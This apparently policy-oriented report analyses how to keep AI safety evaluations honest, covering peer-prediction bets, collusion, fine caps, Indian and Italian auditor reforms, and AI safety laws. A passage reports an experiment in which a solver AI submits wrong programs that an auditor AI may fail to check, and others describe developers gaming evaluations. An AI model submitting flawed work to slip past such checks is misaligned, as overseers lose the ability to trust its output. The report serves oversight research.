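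A false consensus is still possible under all of these payments. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that when people earn a fixed amount for matching, a false consensus pays everyone the maximum. Under the peer truth serum, two evaluators that always said "dangerous" would each earn 40 every time, compared with an average of 3.4 for honest reports.

### What the regulator has to know

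Before any reports come in, the regulator needs a good estimate of how common dangerous AI models are. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) lists this as a requirement of Miller and colleagues' method, along with knowing how people revise their beliefs. If one AI model in 200 were dangerous instead of one in 50, hiding a danger would cost an evaluator only 3.2 under the bet above, so it would lie for the 10. An error of this size seems quite possible for a new kind of AI model.

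The stakes also rise steeply as the tests get worse, because each result then says less about the other. The table shows how far apart the two payments for a "safe" report must be when one AI model in 50 is dangerous:

| Accuracy of each test | Gap between the two payments |
|---|---|
| 95% | 40 |
| 80% | 237 |
| 60% | 3,071 |

The bet works in theory with any positive correlation between the results, but few evaluators would accept a bet of 3,071 on a test barely better than a coin toss.

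The bet also reveals what an evaluator found, but not how much it would gain by lying. Two evaluators with the same result have the same expectations about the other test, even if one would gain 10 by lying and the other 100. The regulator has to set stakes high enough to deter the one with the larger gain, or accept some lies. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, raise a related objection to the generality of Crémer and McLean's result, which requires each person's beliefs about others to reveal that person's own preferences.

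### How collusion limits the bets

If the two evaluators talk to each other, they can both say "safe" every time. Each then gets 2.1 from the regulator and 10 from the developer, and neither pays the 39.

Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, set out a way to analyse collusion between people who also have secrets from each other. Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (published in *Econometrica* in 2000), added correlated information. They consider a government that supplies a public good to two users. Each user values the good highly or less highly, and pays a tax that depends on both users' reports.

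Without collusion, the government can use bets to learn both valuations at no cost and supply the efficient amount. When the correlation is weak, this requires a very heavy tax if both users report a high valuation and a large subsidy if both report a low one. Colluders can exploit both:

1. Two users with high valuations agree that one will claim a low valuation, which spares them the heavy tax.
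2. A user with a high valuation and one with a low valuation both claim low valuations, and they share the subsidy.

To prevent this, the government has to limit the differences between the taxes, which limits the bets. The government then has to leave users with high valuations some of their gain, and it supplies less of the good than would be efficient. A weak correlation, which would otherwise have let the government do as well as it could with full information, now helps very little.

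Laffont and Martimort find that the government can get close to the first best again if the two users' valuations are almost perfectly correlated. Contradictory reports are then so rare that refusing to supply anything when they occur does society little harm. But this relies on each user not knowing the other's valuation. A developer and an evaluator that have seen the same test result have no such private information, so the regulator must again make the fines and rewards outweigh their joint gain from lying.

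A third reporter can help. In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) prevent collusion by "selling the firm" to the colluders. In their example, a buyer needs a good from one of two suppliers, whose costs are independent and anywhere between 0 and 1. In an ordinary auction, the suppliers could collude and push the price up to 1. Under Che and Kim's scheme, the buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the losing bidder, who then pays the winner to do the job. The suppliers bear the whole cost of any manipulation, so they want the cheaper one to do the work.

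Che and Kim's method fails with two people whose information is correlated, but with three or more it works under fairly general conditions. The equivalent for safety reports would be to make the developer and the evaluators bear the 1,000 of harm that a false report does to the public, which would require that they be able to pay it.

An entry fee can also recover the expected gains from collusion, but only if each person decides alone whether to join. Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2020), in *Consulting collusive experts*, study an expert who already knows the agent, as a rating agency may know a borrower. The two can jointly refuse to participate, so the principal can't charge the expert in advance for the profits of collusion. Mookherjee and colleagues compare this to a limit on what the pair can be made to pay. They find that consulting such an expert is usually still worthwhile if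 the principal can vary how much it buys, but the principal should never let the expert do the contracting with the agent.

### When the fine exceeds what people can pay

*Limited liability* means that someone's wealth or the law caps what they can be made to pay. An evaluator that has only 20 loses 20 under any larger fine. According to Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, Jacques Robert showed that Crémer and McLean's result fails when people have limited liability or dislike risk.

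The regulator can often replace the missing part of a fine with a reward. If the evaluators in the example can pay at most 20, the bet on a "safe" report shrinks to a payment of 1.1 for a match and a fine of 20 otherwise. Hiding a danger then costs an evaluator 5.3 and leaves it a gain of 4.7. The regulator can cancel this gain by paying each evaluator 16 whenever both report danger, because an evaluator that has found danger has a 30% chance of collecting the reward. If everyone is honest, this costs the regulator about 0.33 per report. But two evaluators that always said "dangerous" would now get 16 each, compared with 11.1 for always saying "safe", so the regulator would have to retest the AI model before paying.

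A ceiling on fines also lowers the expected fine per lie when an evaluator lies repeatedly. Suppose an evaluator has 100, and the regulator discovers each false report with a probability of 10%. If the fine is 100, a single lie costs the evaluator 10 on average. If it files ten false reports, the regulator has a 65% chance of discovering at least one, but the evaluator can lose its 100 only once, so it expects to lose 65, or 6.5 per lie. Each additional lie adds less to the expected loss, so the fine does less to deter it.

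A *bond* is money that the evaluator deposits in advance and gets back if no fine falls due. It lets the regulator collect a fine even if the evaluator has spent or hidden its other money or closed down. But an evaluator that has 20 can't deposit 39 of its own. If it borrows the other 19 and can't repay the loan after a fine, the lender bears that part of the fine. The lender then has a reason to watch the evaluator, but it may not know any more about the tests than the regulator does. The regulator must also hold the bond until a lie would probably have come to light, which may take years.

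Insurance can ensure that a fine is paid, but it can also remove the deterrent. An evaluator that pays a fixed premium loses nothing more when the insurer pays its fine of 39. An honest evaluator has good reason to buy this cover, because about one in twenty of its "safe" reports will lead to a fine. The insurer can exclude lies only if it can tell them from honest errors, in which case the regulator could use the same method. Insurance preserves some of the deterrent if the evaluator pays part of each fine or if its premium rises after a claim.

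A regulator can punish an evaluator that has no cash by revoking its licence, which takes away its future profits. If those profits are worth 80, the threat of revocation deters as much as a fine of 80. The threat has no effect on an evaluator that is about to close or could earn as much in another business. A regulator with only two competent evaluators may also be reluctant to ban one, so each may expect to keep its licence, much as the buyer and seller expected to revive a cancelled sale.

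Honest mistakes make licences especially difficult to use. If an evaluator lost its licence the first time it said "safe" and the other evaluator said "dangerous", an honest evaluator would have a 65% chance of losing it within 20 "safe" reports. Withdrawing licences for frequent disagreement over a longer period can be worse, because honest evaluators may lose theirs first. If one AI model in 50 is dangerous, an evaluator that never runs a test and always says "safe" disagrees with an honest colleague in only 6.8% of cases, while an honest evaluator disagrees in 9.5%.

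Counting how often an evaluator reports a danger that its colleague also finds would be better. An honest evaluator does so for about 2% of AI models, and the idle one never does. An honest evaluator must report on about 200 models before its chance of having no such match falls below 2%, so this method suits evaluators that test many models.

### Why a larger fine may lead to fewer inspections

The calculations of expected fines so far have taken the chance of discovery as given. But if inspectors choose when to inspect, that chance depends on how often they expect to find something.

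Suppose developers gain 100 by skipping a required safety test, and the fine is 500 if an inspector finds out. An inspection costs her 30 in time and effort, and catching a violation brings her 150. If nobody skipped the test, she would stop inspecting. If she stopped, everybody would skip it. So the equilibrium lies in between, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour:

1. Developers are indifferent when the chance of an inspection times 500 equals 100, so she inspects 20% of them.
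2. The inspector is indifferent when the share of violators times 150 equals 30, so 20% of developers skip the test.

If the fine rises to 1,000, an inspection rate of 10%, half the earlier rate, is enough to make developers indifferent between complying and violating. The share of violators stays at 20% because neither the inspector's cost nor her reward has changed.

| | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
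|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 20% | 20% |
| The fine rises to 1,000 | 10% | 20% |
| Catching a violator brings the inspector 300 | 20% | 10% |
| An inspection costs her 15 | 20% | 10% |
| She loses another 50 when she inspects an honest developer | 20% | 40% |

To reduce violations, the designer therefore has to change the inspector's incentives. Punishing inspectors for bothering honest firms is risky because they are then willing to inspect only when violations are common, as the last row shows.

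The result holds only if the fine exceeds the gain from the violation, an inspection is worth its cost when a violation is certain, and the inspector's reward does not depend on the fine. If she kept the 500 herself, the violation rate would fall to 6%, but she would gain from false accusations, as any other recipient of fines would.

Most importantly, the inspector must be free to adjust how often it inspects. If the regulator instead commits to inspecting a random 21% of developers whatever it finds, a fine of 500 deters all of them. Doubling the fine would let it cut inspections to 11% and still deter everyone. The regulator will face pressure to abandon the commitment after a few years in which every inspection finds nothing, so it would help to fix the budget in advance and have someone else select the developers at random.

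Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* for two AI models, a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to check the answers. They add that the equilibrium is generally not stable, so behaviour need not settle there. Violations might fall after a fine goes up, then rise again once inspections drop off, so the first year's figures could make the larger fine look more effective than it is.

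Agarwal and colleagues tested a way around the problem by changing the rewards during training. Their solver either wrote a program or declined, and their auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for both. The share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed at about 60% under two fixed sets of rewards. On 400 tasks from a different benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted wrong programs for 57%, compared with 84% for one trained with a simple fixed reward. But the first solver also declined far more often and solved fewer tasks.

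The experiment supports adjusting the auditor's rewards along with the solver's, although each method had only one training run. It doesn't test whether a larger penalty alone leaves violations unchanged, because the controller switched between whole sets of rewards. The results are also weak evidence about how human inspectors and firms would respond, because the two AI models learned by gradual training.

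## Choosing and paying external evaluators

The inspector in the earlier example could choose when to inspect, and the developers she inspected could not dismiss her. Many auditors have less freedom, because the company they audit hires them, pays them and can replace them the following year. Even without a bribe, such an auditor has a reason to report what the company wants, in order to keep it as a client. India and Italy have both tried taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party, and researchers have measured the effects.

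### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who measures its air and water pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. For example, an audit firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify an auditor who files inaccurate reports.

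*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants that needed these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

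1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges could not compete for the audits themselves.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

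Late in the second year, the colleges also visited some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table shows roughly how many readings were within the legal limits.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Difference, water pollutants only | 27 points | 11 points |
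| Difference, air pollutants only | 31 points | -3 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old rules, auditors had often reported readings just inside the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Under the new rules, the auditors' share fell to 39%, but the colleges' share was only 14%, so some auditors were still inventing readings just inside the limit.

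In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants that did not pay them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change. The Gujarat auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed, whatever their unconscious biases. Duflo and colleagues mention psychological research suggesting that such biases prevent auditors from staying impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

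The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which face the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the average effect. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had other evidence that these readings were genuine.

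### Which parts of the Gujarat reform mattered

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because the plants received all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay its auditor. Without random assignment, auditors could still win clients by being known for leniency. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip it.

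The accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence about its separate effect. At the plants under the new rules, reported pollution had been falling during the first year. When the accuracy pay started, reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants. This is weaker evidence than the main results because it depends on nothing else having changed at that moment in only one group. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks had a separate effect, since auditors at plants under the old rules reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of their clients.

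Higher pay alone probably does not explain why auditors did the work honestly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest work added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was only 21,000 above the old price. Even with the accuracy pay, inventing readings could pay better. At these average figures, and before the costs that every auditor had, an honest auditor in the top half kept 52,500 - 26,000 = 26,500 rupees, while one who invented readings and ended up in the bottom quarter kept 35,000. Auditors who did the work probably also feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme.

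The pay formula would need changes before anyone used it for AI evaluators. It ranks auditors against each other, so a quarter of them get the lowest rate even if all are honest. It also averages errors across pollutants, which lets a reading that is too high cancel out one that is too low. With only a few evaluators, a fixed margin of error for each test would be fairer.

### Randomly drawn auditors in Italy

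Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied a larger reform that mainly changed who chose the auditor. Every Italian municipality has an outside auditor, who checks its budget and advises on it. Mayors chose these auditors until a 2011 law introduced a random draw, which applied to each municipality once its current auditor's three-year term ended. These terms ended at different times between 2012 and 2015, for reasons unrelated to the reform, so Vannutelli could compare municipalities that already had a randomly drawn auditor with those still waiting for one.

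Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and mayors reappointed 57% for a second term. Afterwards, both figures were 1% or less. The share of auditors with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%.

Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt and increased their net surplus by 8%, without cutting spending. Their property tax revenue rose by more than 20%, mainly because they taxed more property rather than raising the rates. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the study has no second set of measurements to compare with the auditors' reports, so it shows that independent auditors improved municipal finances but not how often the earlier auditors had misreported those finances.

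Personal ties and hopes of reappointment both seem to have mattered. The improvement was larger where the mayor's last auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. It was also concentrated in places where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. But some of the improvement came from new people rather than new incentives. Almost 14,000 auditors joined the pool after the reform, and in small municipalities these newcomers accounted for most of the effect. Larger municipalities could draw only experienced auditors, but their finances still improved.

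Random selection may pick someone who knows less about the job. Vannutelli found that the benefits increased with the auditor's expertise, which suggests a trade-off between avoiding bias and having good information. The reform was also partly reversed in December 2019, when large municipalities persuaded the national government to let them appoint the head of the auditors' committee again.

### AI evaluation has few buyers and few sellers

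AI developers have more control over their evaluators than the Gujarat experiment allowed plants to have over their auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, at the start of 2026, evaluators relied on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. They usually worked under confidential contracts, negotiated with each developer, that set what they could test and publish. Outsiders rarely saw the terms, so they often couldn't tell whether a developer could have vetoed a report or whether an unfavourable one existed.

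Developers also decide how much access evaluators get. Evaluators can usually send questions to the AI model and read its answers, but they rarely see its training data or inner workings. They seldom get more than a few weeks to test it, and sometimes they get only days. A developer may change the model during the tests without telling the evaluators.

Access can influence an evaluator in the same way as money. Suppose an evaluator works with two developers and values each relationship at 50 a year, counting fees, data and reputation. If it thinks an adverse report has a 40% chance of ending one of these relationships, its expected loss from reporting honestly is 20. In the original example, a bribe of 20 was enough to secure a false safety report, but here nobody has offered a bribe, so a regulator has no deal to punish. To offset the loss, the reward for an adverse report would have to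 rise from 40, as in the earlier calculation, to 60. A central fund that took over the fees would remove only part of the problem if the developer still controlled access.

The small number of clients makes this worse. An audit team in Gujarat could have 15 plants, so it would lose about 7% of its work if one plant left. An evaluator that divides its time equally between two AI developers would lose half its work if one left. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent.

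There are also few evaluators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety tests of the most advanced AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous capabilities, has between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by AI models, has between 15 and 20. By comparison, Italy could draw from more than 20,000 auditors. If only two organisations can test for a particular danger, a random draw gives a developer the same evaluator half the time, so both organisations still have a reason to keep that developer happy.

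Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same terms. In December 2025, METR and seven other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on standards. Its proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluations cover access to AI models, payments that depend on the result, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. A developer could still hire someone outside the forum, so the conditions will have more force if regulators, insurers or customers refuse to rely on evaluations that don't meet them.

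### Selling extra attempts

An evaluator that depends on developers can mislead the public without reporting false results. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which six developers compete for users over 40 monthly rounds and one evaluator publishes their benchmark scores. They compared an ordinary version with one in which the evaluator is a company selling services to the developers it ranks. For a fee, a developer can submit several versions of its AI model each month and keep the best score. Paying developers also get early information about much of what a new benchmark will reward.

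The best of ten equally good attempts will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average through luck alone. This is a realistic concern, as Dave and colleagues cite research showing that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before releasing Llama 4.

Dave and colleagues ran the comparison 30 times using simple rules to decide what developers, funders and a regulator would do, but only twice using language models instead. When extra attempts were sold, market concentration rose by 0.041 under the simple rules and fell by 0.029 with the language models, on an index that would reach 1 if one developer had every user. Neither result is statistically convincing.

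The gap between benchmark scores and users' satisfaction widened in both language-model runs, by 0.011 and 0.008. The runs did not support the hypothesis that a captured evaluator would shift users towards developers that invest more in safety. The developer Apex gained 8 percentage points of market share, but the share of its budget spent on safety was about 2 percentage points lower than in the matching ordinary runs. Dave and colleagues think Apex gained market share because it was well placed to use the extra attempts.

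They designed the comparison to make any effect easy to see, for example by removing the usual delay before scores appear. The simulation also concerns performance rankings, not safety reports. But a developer could do the same in safety testing by submitting ten versions of an AI model and publishing only the most reassuring result. To prevent this, the evaluator should publish the number of attempts and the result of each one.

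### Announced tests and small samples

Knowing when the tests will happen can also help a developer avoid detection. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reported a percentage 12 times and exaggerated it by 5 points when it could. An auditor checked four of the reports. When the company knew which four, it reported those honestly and was never caught. When the auditor chose the four at random and kept the choice secret, it caught the company in all 30 runs. However, Burnat and Davidson tried only two simple ways of cheating without knowing the dates.

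The company can also make its exaggeration harder to detect by reporting on fewer cases. If the true figure is near 50%, the auditor's statistical test rejects any error above about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases, but accepts errors of almost 10 points with 100 cases because they could be chance. A minimum sample size solves this, but it can penalise a company that has an honest reason for reporting on few cases.

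Burnat and Davidson's simulation has no payments, so it can't show whether an evaluator would help a company cheat. But it shows two favours an evaluator could do for a client without writing anything false: announcing the test dates and accepting too little evidence. Even under the new rules in Gujarat, only the colleges came unannounced. The auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have switched on its pollution controls for the day.

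### Evaluators inside the company

Developers would find it harder to prepare for evaluators who work on their premises all year. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same. As of early October, these pledges were less than a month old, too recent to have produced evidence on whether embedded evaluators report dangers that others would miss.

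An embedded evaluator could run tests without warning and notice if the developer changed the AI model during testing. This would be a step towards the access Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have, comparable to that of a trusted engineer inside the company. But embedding alone doesn't change who chooses or can dismiss the evaluator, and it could create closer personal ties with the developer's staff. Italian auditors worked alongside mayors for years, and the reform helped most where the new auditor came from far away.

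The pledges are therefore more likely to produce honest reports if they include the following terms:

- Someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator, for a fixed term that can't be renewed.
- The evaluator can take findings to a regulator without the developer's permission.
- The evaluator doesn't help to design the safeguards it will later judge. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for auditing and ended up checking work it had helped to design.
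- Staff must wait before moving between the evaluator and the developer, in either direction, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

A developer could make its promise not to remove an evaluator early more credible by depositing money that goes to a charity if it breaks the promise. As with other fines paid to a third party, the developer and evaluator might try to avoid the payment together, for example by describing a dismissal as a resignation. The evaluator should therefore have to explain any early departure to the regulator in private.

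Trade secrets are a legitimate reason to limit what an evaluator publishes, but the developer needn't be the only judge of what to leave out. In one case, METR read a developer's full safety document and could then say publicly whether the deletions in the published version were reasonable.

### Who should pay

Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to payment by the developer, including a levy on the whole industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or business customers. They recommend more research instead of choosing one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The main options have different weaknesses:

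| Who pays | What can go wrong | Signs of capture |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It can look for a lenient evaluator | Fees are below the cost of the tests, and evaluators lose clients after adverse reports |
| A pool funded by all developers | They can influence whoever runs the pool | The pool drops strict evaluators, or developers give them less access |
| The government | It may want its own country's developers to succeed | Budgets fall or publication slows down after adverse reports |

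Having the developer pay the evaluator is the easiest option to arrange and has the worst record. Besides their own results, Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Paying evaluators from a shared pool has the best experimental support, because it was part of the Gujarat reform. But the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well a pool would work if the industry ran it. A regulator or another independent body should probably choose the evaluators and fix the developers' contributions in advance.

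The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues note that it publishes more about its methods and findings than most government evaluators, but still only a limited amount. It doesn't depend on developers for money, but a public evaluator without a legal right of access still needs their cooperation.

Insurers want accurate estimates of the losses they may have to cover, so they have a reason to hire strict evaluators. But they cover losses only up to the policy limit. If a false report causes 1,000 in harm and the policy covers 100, the insurer has little reason to pay for tests that would prevent the other 900.

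Under any of these arrangements, it may be hard to tell whether an evaluator is biased. Duflo and colleagues had thousands of readings, so they could see that too many were just inside the limit. Developers release too few major AI models for a similar pattern to show up quickly in the overall verdicts. But each evaluation contains many tasks, and a second organisation could repeat a random fifth of them. A government institute could do this for private evaluators, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, provided it didn't compete with them for work. The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the model the first evaluator tested, or it could blame any difference in results on a later update.

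## Fines for false safety reports by AI developers

California and the European Union can now fine an AI developer for a false safety report, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. These laws penalise the developer if the authorities discover a false or missing report. None of them fines two parties because their reports differ, or lets one party pay to challenge the other. Whether they work therefore depends mainly on whether the fine, multiplied by the chance of discovery, exceeds what the developer gains by lying.

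### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to "frontier" AI models, meaning those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of its duties fall on large developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, sets out what they must do:

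- Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- Publish a report on each new AI model that summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using AI models inside the company.
- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
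- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Illinois copied most of this and added a compulsory independent audit each year, which neither California's law nor New York's RAISE Act requires (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as otherwise "substantially harmonized".

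*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act covers fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act's rules, answers a request for information misleadingly, or refuses to let the Commission evaluate its model.

| | California | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Fines since 2 August 2026 |
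| Who checks | The state, with no compulsory audit | An independent auditor every year, and the state | The Commission, which can demand documents and access |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Honest mistakes | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable | Exempt unless negligent |

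The Illinois caps come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Neither SB 53 nor Article 101 names a recipient for the money, so it presumably goes into public funds.

California's law forbids every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A developer with revenue of $400 million could therefore break the rule without owing the penalty.

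Evaluators face less legal risk than developers. The penalties in SB 53 and Article 101 apply only to developers. In Illinois the lead auditor must sign the report, but the ban on false statements covers only developers' statements. An auditor who knowingly signed a false report might still face a fraud claim under ordinary law. Deterrence depends only on the sum of the developer's and evaluator's fines, so leaving evaluators out doesn't weaken it if the developer's fine is large enough.

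### An accord without fines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

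A company that breaks the Accord owes nothing, so it risks only its reputation and its relations with the government. State law may give the promises some indirect force. If a developer falsely claimed that an outside auditor had approved its controls, it could violate California's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the fine would be for the false claim, so a developer that openly declined to hire an auditor would owe nothing under that ban.

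### Which lies the caps can deter

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of 20 billion hides a dangerous test result and gains 50 million from an earlier release, and the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering the lie. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a euro is worth a dollar. The laws offer the evaluator no reward for an adverse report, so the developer's fine must be at least 500 million to make lying unprofitable.

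| | Largest fine | Expected fine | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 600 million | 60 million | 8.3% |
| California | 1 million | 0.1 million | No chance is high enough |
| Illinois, first violation | 1 million | 0.1 million | No chance is high enough |
| Illinois, later violation | 3 million | 0.3 million | No chance is high enough |

Only the EU's maximum fine could deter this lie. California's would be too small even if the state discovered every false report. A court could count several violations in one report, but to deter the lie it would need to find 500 and impose the maximum fine for each. Legislators cut the California bill's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the higher figure would have made little difference here.

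Developers may also be deterred by the risk of losing customers, facing lawsuits or having to give up the release if they are caught. If a developer caught lying in California had to give up the whole 50 million as well as pay the fine, the state would still need a 98% chance of catching it to deter the lie. With a 10% chance of being caught, the developer's losses besides the fine would have to total 499 million.

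The state caps are better suited to missing reports than to false ones. Anyone can see that a developer has released an AI model without publishing the required document, so discovery is almost certain. With a 95% chance of paying $1 million, a developer that skips a report faces an expected fine of $950,000. That is probably more than it would cost to write the report, but less than the developer would lose by admitting that a valuable AI model is dangerous.

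The EU's advantage is also smaller than it appears in the table. A fine of 3% of turnover with a 10% chance of discovery has an expected cost of 0.3% of turnover, or about one day's revenue. If an early release raised the developer's revenue by 10% for a month, the developer would gain 167 million, and the fine would deter the lie only if the chance of discovery were at least 28%.

Several features of Article 101 could lower the expected fine further. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, which could bring them below the 500 million needed in the example. It must also prove intent or negligence. If it could do so in only half the cases it discovered, the fine would have to be 1 billion, which is above the cap. The cap also depends on the previous year's turnover, so a developer whose turnover grew from 6 billion last year to 20 billion this year could be fined at most 180 million.

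Developers of this size could pay far larger fines than the law allows, so the law, rather than their wealth, limits their liability. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its largest fine for lying about such a risk is $1 million, a thousandth of that damage threshold.

### What an auditor would know

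The theory of disagreement fines assumes that two parties know the same facts, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee that a second party exists. A developer has to describe how it uses outside evaluators and how much they were involved with each AI model, but it could report that they were hardly involved.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the compulsory audit as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, not whether an AI model is dangerous. An auditor could confirm, without repeating any tests, that a developer had run the ones it promised. The auditor might therefore find nothing wrong even if the developer had made a capable AI model fail those tests by running them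 badly.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions protect trade secrets, but they leave an honest auditor with less evidence if the developer later disputes the findings, so the auditor may know that a statement is false and be unable to prove it in court.

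The state may know even less, because the developer receives the audit report first and can redact it. The developer has 30 days to publish the redacted report, and it sends the same version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access to the report, the developer can still redact it. The developer must explain each redaction as far as secrecy allows and keep the full report for as long as the AI model is in use, plus five years. A later lawsuit might therefore reveal the redacted parts, but a routine review would not.

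The good-faith exemption raises a similar problem. It protects developers whose tests gave the wrong answer by chance, as any workable scheme has to. But to apply it, a court must decide what the developer believed and whether that belief was reasonable, which may depend on unrecorded conversations. The EU's negligence standard is easier to prove because a careless developer is liable even if it believed its own report.

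Of these rules, the Commission's right to conduct its own evaluation of an AI model comes closest to a cross-check, because the result doesn't depend on what the developer and its evaluator have agreed to say. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as giving misleading information, so a developer with something to hide can't lower its maximum fine by refusing.

### Public reports and private deals

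Baliga and Sjöström's protection against secret deals works only if colluders cannot prove what they reported. Under Illinois's audit requirements, an auditor could prove what it reported, because the published report includes the auditor's conclusions, the names of the people involved and the lead auditor's signature. If a developer had promised an auditor more work in return for a clean report, the developer could see from the report that the auditor had kept its side of the deal.

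Illinois bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. That rules out an open bonus for a clean report. But the developer still chooses the auditor every year, and the law's audit section doesn't stop it from dropping a firm after an adverse report.

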